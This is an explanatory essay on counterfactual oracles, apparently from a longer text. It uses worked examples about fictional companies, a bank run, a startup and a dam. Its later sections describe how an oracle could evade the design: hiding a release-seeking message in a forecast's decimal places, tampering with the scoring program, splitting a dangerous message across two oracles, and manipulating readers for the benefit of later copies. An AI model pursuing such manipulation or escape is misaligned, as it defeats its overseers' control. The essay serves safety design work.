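Erasing answers less often leaves the best answer unchanged but slows learning, because the oracle gets feedback only on erased answers. If developers erase one answer in 100, they need about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored answers.

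The questions must also be ones that an automated system can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Answers can be any length, though, and one episode can include many questions, in which case the oracle's reward is the sum of its scores.

### Two modes and the arrow each one cuts

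In their 2019 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe the design as a biased coin flip between two modes, each with its own diagram.

In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is zero whether or not the answer is correct. This removes the arrows into the reward. The arrow from the answer to the state of the world remains, as it should, because people ask questions to act on the answers.

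In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so it doesn't affect the state of the world. The reward still depends directly on both the answer and the world, because the score compares the answer with what happens. The oracle therefore still has to predict what will really happen.

Neither diagram contains the full path from the answer through the world to the reward. Everitt and colleagues say that in reward mode the oracle has an incentive to influence the world but no ability to do so, because they were using an earlier definition of an incentive that doesn't require a path from the decision. Under the later path test, also from Everitt and colleagues, there is no control incentive on the world in either mode.

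In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues draw both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and the arrow to the reward comes only from the counterfactual world. The coin flip is a practical way to train for this objective because the counterfactual world sometimes occurs and developers can observe it.

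### Real outcomes without influence

With advance approval, the rating can be only as good as the evaluator's forecast. A counterfactual oracle's scoring system can compare the hidden answer with the real outcome, because the answer didn't influence that outcome. MONA's rule against scoring by outcomes therefore doesn't apply. In the loan experiment, the frozen model read the agent's summary before deciding, but only the scoring system reads a hidden answer.

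The design works for forecasts but not directly for actions. The clinic's owner could ask an oracle when the inspector will certify the wiring. The developers would occasionally hide the forecast and score it against the date the certificate appears in the city's files. They couldn't test the proposal "close the walls now" this way, because if they hide it and nobody carries it out, there is no outcome to score.

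One solution is to have the system predict the human's judgment instead. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes an evaluator who labels a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has decided what to do. At the clinic, the assistant would usually act on its prediction of what the owner would tell it to do. On a few random occasions, the owner would give that instruction without having seen the prediction, and the developers would use it for training. As long as the assistant can't predict which occasions these will be, it can't behave well only on them. This method is close to approval direction and related to decoupled approval.

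Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, connected counterfactual oracles to ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). The erasure event selects a training example, and the real outcome is its label. Whoever produces the label can see the question but must not be influenced by the oracle's answer. The oracle keeps learning, so it can adjust as the world changes.

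The diagram for approval-directed agents relies on the assumption that the answer doesn't affect the label. Erasure makes that assumption true in the cases that determine the score. But the assistant can still influence the owner on other days. If it flatters the owner for a month, the opinions the owner forms will also affect how they label a randomly chosen question.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react. A company that would have earned $b$ then earns

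$$F = 0.7b + 0.6o,$$

where $o$ is the published forecast.

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting profits in a world where nobody had read them. For a company with $b = 6$, it learns to forecast 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8,$$

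so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

They didn't train an oracle on published forecasts, but its best answer is easy to calculate. With a squared-error score, it wants the forecast to equal the resulting profit:

$$o = 4.2 + 0.6o, \qquad \text{so} \qquad o = \frac{4.2}{0.4} = 10.5.$$

The oracle can forecast earnings of 10.5 and be exactly right, because the company would have earned 6 if nobody had read a forecast, and the announcement adds 4.5.

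The result is worse under the rule $2oF - o^2$, which was equivalent to squared error when nobody read the answer. Substituting the profit after publication gives

$$2o(4.2 + 0.6o) - o^2 = 8.4o + 0.2o^2,$$

which keeps growing as the forecast rises. The oracle would then announce the highest number it could. With $b = 6$ throughout, the three cases are:

| Scoring | Forecast | Profit after publication |
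| --- | --- | --- |
| Only hidden forecasts, either rule | 6 | 7.8 |
| Published forecasts, squared error | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Published forecasts, $2oF - o^2$, with forecasts capped at 20 | 20 | 16.2 |

The counterfactual oracle is less accurate than the squared-error oracle once people read its answer. Its advantage is that its reward doesn't depend on investors' reactions, so it has no incentive to choose a forecast for its effect on them. In this example, the error is 30% of $b$ for every company. If questions about all the companies are equally common, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19.

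The experiment is mainly evidence that the algebra is correct. The network saw only which company the question was about, so it couldn't have planned to influence investors under either kind of training.

### Which world the forecast describes

An investor might reasonably object that 6 answers the wrong question. Heitzig (2026) makes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, arguing that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes a world they aren't in. The objection matters most when people react strongly to the forecast. Reading a forecast of next week's rainfall doesn't change the weather, so the counterfactual forecast is the same as an ordinary one.

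Long before AI safety was a field, economists and philosophers argued for decades about whether predictions of social events could be correct at all once they were made public, as Heitzig recounts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist. But there may be several. In the bank example, the forecaster can predict either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run and be right either way, a choice that a counterfactual oracle never has to make.

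Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values according to a fixed rule. For simple questions, if reactions are suitably monotonic, the set is an interval. It runs from the outcome when people have no forecast to the value the forecast approaches as it is repeatedly published and corrected. For the company, the corrections go 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5, so the oracle would report "between 6 and 10.5". This avoids favoring any one outcome but gives a less precise answer.

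More recent designs also use the counterfactual question. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals. They suggest asking it what would happen if its output were deleted immediately. A second copy of the system could then assess, without changing the answer, whether showing it to people would cause harm.

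*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that relies less on that question. The predictor may forecast the effects of publishing its own answers, but its training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards it for those effects. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. As with a counterfactual oracle, an answer's influence must not affect its score. But this system's forecast can include the effects of publication, so it could report 10.5 for the company, while a counterfactual oracle reports 6.

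### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. It must choose from a short list of answers that its developers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". It might still prefer a message that would persuade someone to release it, but no such message is on the list.

Because people read and act on the answer, this design can handle questions that a counterfactual oracle can't. Suppose a funder asks which of several research projects is most promising. The funder can support the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder's judgment can be entirely subjective, so no automated system has to measure success.

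The short list limits what the oracle can say, but the oracle still has an incentive to make its answer come true. If the newspaper's AI could choose only between 10%, 60% and 90%, it would earn the same score for 10% as for 90%, so its reward wouldn't favor the forecast that spares the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it.

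The reward also has to cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose answers of five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the developers ask each of two oracles for half of a ten-bit answer. This is safe if the developers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a message that neither could have sent alone.

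## How counterfactual oracles lose their advantage

An ordinary oracle is scored on answers that people have read, so it can raise its score by influencing the outcomes it predicts. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on hidden answers, but this removes the incentive only if those answers stay hidden, a program can score them, and the oracle optimizes only for reward within its own episode. If any of these conditions fails, the oracle's answers can again affect its reward by influencing events. Even when all three hold, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can make the prediction less useful to people who do read it.

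### Leaks

The fictional companies from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment show how much a leak matters. A company earns $b$ if nobody reads a forecast and $0.7b + 0.6o$ if everyone reads the forecast $o$. As an illustration that goes beyond their experiment, suppose a share $q$ of investors sees the answer even during an erasure, and profits respond in proportion. The profit that determines the score is then

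$$F = (1-q)\,b + q\,(0.7b + 0.6o) = b(1-0.3q) + 0.6q\,o,$$

so the forecast affects the profit again. Under squared error, the best forecast is the one that comes true:

$$o = \frac{b(1-0.3q)}{1-0.6q}.$$

The rule $2oF - o^2$ favored the same forecast as squared error when nobody could read the answer, but a leak separates the two. The best forecast under that rule is $b(1-0.3q)/(1-1.2q)$ as long as $q$ is below 5/6, and above that the forecast has no upper limit. For a company with $b = 6$:

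| Share of investors who see the hidden answer | Best forecast, squared error | Best forecast, $2oF - o^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 6.19 | 6.61 |
| 50% | 7.29 | 12.75 |
| 100% | 10.5 | No limit |

With a 50% leak, the rule $2oF - o^2$ leads the oracle to forecast 12.75 for a company that then earns 8.93. Developers who can't rule out a leak should therefore prefer squared error, under which a small leak does little harm.

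Partial secrecy also limits the oracle's choice of outcomes. In the bank example, a published forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would be accurate. If fewer than about 80% of depositors see a hidden forecast, only one forecast can be accurate, because the chance of a run then changes by less than the forecast does.

These figures assume that influence adds up across many readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case is a message that persuades somebody to release the oracle, and one reader may be enough for that. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, an honest answer averages 0.9, and the oracle can hide such a message in the last decimal places of its forecast at a cost of 0.001. If the wrong person reads it before scoring with probability $q$, sending the message is worth

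$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0.899,$$

which is more than 0.9 once $q$ is above about 1%. Rounding every forecast to two digits would leave much less room for a message.

### People and programs as scorers

Some questions need a human judge. If the clinic's owner asks an oracle why the inspection is late, the explanation can't be checked against a date in the city's files, so a person has to decide whether it is right. The reward then depends on that person's opinion, and the oracle can gain by being persuasive, as the shopping assistants did.

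As one remedy, the judge could write an explanation without seeing the oracle's, and a program could compare the two. This follows the principle in Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that only an automated system should see the answer during a training episode. But this method trains the oracle to predict the judge's explanation, which may be worse than the one the oracle could have given.

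A scoring program can have weaknesses too. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online post by Michaël Trazzi, suggested that the highest-scoring answer might subtly change the scoring machine so that it always reports a match. People wouldn't notice, because they have agreed not to look at hidden answers. Another commenter replied that developers should settle the correct value before anyone sees the answer, then have a program compute a simple distance between that value and the answer.

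That reply is fairly convincing when the answer is a number, since a program that subtracts one stored number from another gives an oracle little to exploit. It is less convincing when the answer is a long document, because interpreting one takes a more complicated program, such as another language model. The record of what happened also needs protection, because an oracle that could alter the company's reported profits wouldn't need to attack the program that reads them.

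The first commenter complained more broadly that such designs rely on winning "a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligent system. Someone replied that this describes all of AI safety. The complaint seems to apply more to the scorer than to the erasure, because erasure removes the oracle's reason to influence investors, while a secure scorer only makes tampering harder.

One commenter also raised a problem with giving the oracle zero reward whenever people read its answer. Under squared error, zero is a perfect score. If developers erase one answer in 100, an answer that the oracle has tried ten times has a 90% chance of having received only zeros, in which case it will look perfect however bad it is. The commenter accepted the simple fix of skipping the learning step for answers that people read.

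### Asking again after an erasure

When an erasure hides an oracle's answer, the person who asked still wants to know, so it is natural to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If an erasure hides oracle A's profit forecast and investors then read oracle B's, A's best forecast is the profit that follows from their having read B's.

In the company example, without a third oracle, B forecasts 6 and A forecasts the resulting profit, about 7.8. Each additional reserve oracle moves A's forecast closer to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast. A's own hidden answer still has no effect on its score, but B's answer now affects A's reward by influencing investors, so A can exploit this effect only by coordinating with B.

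In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, a reader asked why the oracle couldn't assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be forecasting a very unlikely world, in which the user keeps asking, loses every answer, and probably acts frustrated. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is 1 in 10 billion. Armstrong preferred to discourage repeated questions.

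This can also happen without repeated questions. Suppose two investment firms each run a counterfactual oracle and hide answers at different times. Whenever one firm hides its forecast, the other's is public, so each oracle learns to predict profits when investors have read its rival's forecast. Each forecast moves toward 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other, and both settle at the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, even though neither oracle was rewarded for steering investors.

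In the bank example, two such oracles would settle at 10% if both started below 60%, and at 90% if both started above it. Hiding all the forecasts at the same time would prevent this, but the firms would have to agree on when to do so.

### Oracles that care about later episodes

According to Trazzi, the design's biggest assumption is that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current answer. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would realize that a nearly identical copy of itself will soon face a similar question. If it wants that copy to do well, it still has a reason to persuade people to release it, and it has the chance to do so because people read most of its answers.

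In this case, rare erasures make the design less safe. Suppose a manipulative answer scores $d$ points less than an honest one. Once people read it, it gains later copies $G$ points, to which the oracle gives a weight of $w$. An ordinary oracle receives a score for every answer, so long-term manipulation pays only if $wG > d$. A counterfactual oracle receives a score with probability $\varepsilon$, so manipulation pays if

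$$(1-\varepsilon)\,wG > \varepsilon d.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100, the condition is $wG > d/99$, so much less concern for the future is enough to make a counterfactual oracle manipulative than an ordinary one. This comparison leaves out an ordinary oracle's incentive to influence the outcome it is currently predicting. Erasing half the answers would raise the threshold back to $d$, but people would lose half their forecasts.

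A reader of *Oracle paper* described an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The reader objected that this assumes the AI will cooperate. Armstrong answered that developers define the reward, so they can limit it to one episode and, if necessary, train the oracle that way.

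Armstrong's answer is right about the reward, but training doesn't necessarily produce a system that optimizes only for that reward. What it produces depends partly on the learning algorithm. If each update uses only the score on one hidden answer, the algorithm doesn't credit an answer for making later questions easier.

But suppose developers keep a model unchanged whenever it succeeds and replace it with a random one whenever it fails. A model that succeeds 99% of the time because its answers make later questions easier has a 37% chance of lasting 100 episodes. One that succeeds 90% of the time has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. This procedure favors models that influence later episodes, even though it evaluates only the current one.

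An oracle might also coordinate with copies that it can't affect. Another reader of *Oracle paper* considered answers that would lead to the release of every oracle. If an oracle gives such an answer, it has some evidence that similar oracles have already done the same, and that one of them might free it just before its shutdown. As in Newcomb's problem, the choice makes the good result look more likely without causing it.

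If release is worth 1 and the answer lowers the reward by $d$ when it is scored, giving that answer looks worthwhile once it raises the estimated chance of release by more than $\varepsilon d$. With a 1 in 100 chance of scoring ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and $d = 0.5$, the threshold is half a percentage point.

An oracle that follows causal decision theory ignores this kind of evidence. A commenter on Trazzi's post thought the design probably requires such an oracle, or something close to it. The commenter saw a problem with functional and updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses roughly as if for all its copies. As with hindsight approval in Oesterheld's analysis, the result depends on the agent's decision theory.

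### A forecast for the wrong world

One benefit of the leaks and repeated questions was that they made the oracle's published forecasts more accurate. If half the investors see answers meant to be hidden, the oracle forecasts a profit of 7.29, and publishing that forecast produces a profit of 8.57. The error is 1.29, compared with 1.8 when all those answers stay hidden. Trazzi warned that such predictions could become arbitrarily wrong once people read them. A commenter hoped that the errors would be small because the oracle isn't looking for self-confirming answers, but their size depends on how strongly people react.

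Heitzig objects that people who read the answer aren't in the world it describes. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup gets. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true, although the 80% forecast is unstable.

If the oracle gives no answer, the startup has a 40% chance, so a counterfactual oracle would presumably report 40%. By Heitzig's formula, announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%. Announcing 31% instead would lower it to 23%, and further corrections lead to 10%.

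An ordinary oracle is accurate here, but its forecast has too much influence over the outcome. Under squared error, its two best forecasts are 0%, which leaves the startup a 5% chance, and 100%, which gives it a 95% chance. Both have an expected error of 0.05, so the score doesn't favor the forecast that helps the founder.

Heitzig's solution, reporting a set of values, needs a rule that picks out exactly one set. Let $f(C)$ be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. Requiring $f(C)$ to lie inside $C$ is too weak. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass, so something still has to choose between them, and "anything from 0% to 100%" always passes. Heitzig requires instead that

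$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

If a reader acts on any subset of the set, the resulting probability must also be in the set. Every probability in the set must also result from acting on some subset. The Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It always includes the probability that results from giving no answer, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

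For the founder, the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because corrections that start from 40% never reach them. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that must include every forecast that would come true, which here gives 10% to 90%. The resulting chances follow from the formula in the example:

| What the oracle reports | Announcement | Chance of success afterward |
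| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 40% |
| The counterfactual forecast | 40% | 31% |
| The best-scoring forecast, squared error | 0% or 100% | 5% or 95% |
| Heitzig's smallest set | 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40% | About 22% |
| Heitzig's even-handed set | 10% to 90% | About 41% |

The sets remove the oracle's choice but not its influence. Heitzig accepts this influence because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. The founder might be less willing to accept it, since hearing the smallest set nearly halves her chances. The even-handed set doesn't harm her chances in this way, but it tells her very little. Someone still has to decide in advance which rule to use.

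An oracle that announces sets must also predict how people would react to every set it might announce, but only the announced set leads to an observed outcome. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions. A counterfactual oracle has an advantage here, because erasures provide real examples of the case it forecasts.

Researchers working on Scientist AI have supported both kinds of question. According to Heitzig, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and six coauthors, suggests asking only counterfactual questions, as does a 2026 report by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues for the AI safety organization LawZero. Heitzig and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* both raise the concern that an AI that only makes predictions could still choose among self-fulfilling ones.

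Bengio and colleagues allow questions about the effects of published answers and leave that choice to separate code. The predictor treats a published answer as a value that somebody sets from outside, so publication changes its forecasts about the future but not its beliefs about the past. The code looks for an answer $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)),$$

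where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of the probability of $y$ given $x$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer. If several values qualify, the code's criteria can favor a safer one. If none qualifies, it can choose a value that comes close. For the founder, it would have to choose among 10%, 80% and 90%. Heitzig offers the smallest set as a possible criterion for this step, but notes that the code publishes one answer, not a set.

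This seems better than leaving the choice to the predictor, as long as training really gives the predictor no stake in the result. Bengio and colleagues never choose between versions of the predictor based on the consequences of their published answers. Those consequences can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

People sometimes need a forecast that stops being accurate once it's published. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. Suppose a dam has a 70% chance of failing, and engineers will reinforce it only if the forecast is above 50%. Reinforcing it would cut the chance to 10%. A counterfactual oracle reports 70%, the engineers reinforce the dam, and the forecast is then far too high.

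No forecast for the dam comes true once published. A forecast of 50% comes closest and scores best under squared error, but it leaves the dam as it was. Separate code that minimized the mismatch between a forecast and the result of publishing it would publish 50% unless its safety criteria overruled that choice. Of these forecasts, only the counterfactual one saves the dam, although it is the least accurate after publication.

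### Erasing answers only in the plan

Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle gives users an answer every time. It learns a model of the world from past observations and plans inside an altered copy of that model, where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens in the copy and shows that answer to real users. The answer can't affect the outcome in the copy, so the oracle gains nothing there by influencing readers.

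However, the learned model must predict what people do when they see a blank screen, which never happens naturally in its data. A model trained only on published company forecasts might learn the formula $0.7b + 0.6o$ perfectly and still treat a blank screen as a forecast of 0. It would then predict a profit of 4.2 instead of 6.

Holtman notes that the random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design solve this problem by supplying real examples. Examples can also come from past occasions when people received the answer to a different question, but only if that answer told them nothing about the current one. A forecast for one company may not meet this condition, because it can change what investors expect from its competitors.

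The design also assumes that the oracle's answers come from planning in the altered model. Holtman specifies an agent that works this way, but a neural network trained to give good answers might not. Holtman also acknowledges that the earlier problem with repeated questions returns if people in the planning model respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

One commenter on Trazzi's post suggested a related method that collects real examples. Developers would gather data using random answers and decide at random whether anyone reads each one. The oracle would then choose the answer that would score best if the world developed as it does after an empty answer. The commenter thought that random answers would almost never be dangerous and that the zero rewards and shutdowns were unnecessary.

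### Compared with an ordinary oracle

Neither design has an advantage on questions like how much rain will fall next week, where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the rewards for such questions "top answer preserving".

For other questions, whether a counterfactual oracle keeps its advantage can depend on how answers are scored. Suppose an oracle names the company that will be most profitable, and being named adds 3 to a company's profit. Companies that would have earned 25, 24 and 23 would each finish first if named, so a reward based on rank lets the oracle pick any of them. A reward based on the margin over the best competitor favors the company with 25, whose margin would be 4, compared with 2 and 1 for the others. When the two designs tie, an ordinary oracle is more practical because it can learn from every answer instead of one in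 100.

A counterfactual oracle is better when people react so strongly that an ordinary oracle's answer could lead to very different outcomes, as with the startup or the bank run. It is also better for warnings that people should act on. In both cases, a program must be able to check the outcome, the erasure must cover every oracle people might consult, and the oracle must give almost no weight to later episodes. Under squared error, a small leak to ordinary readers reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it.

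A counterfactual oracle is less useful when people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast and only one forecast would come true, as with the fictional companies. In that example, an ordinary oracle scored by squared error still has an incentive to influence investors, but it gets a perfect score only if it gives the accurate forecast.

A counterfactual oracle can also be less safe if it optimizes for later episodes as well as the current one. Most of its answers reach people without being scored, so a manipulative answer usually doesn't lower its score.
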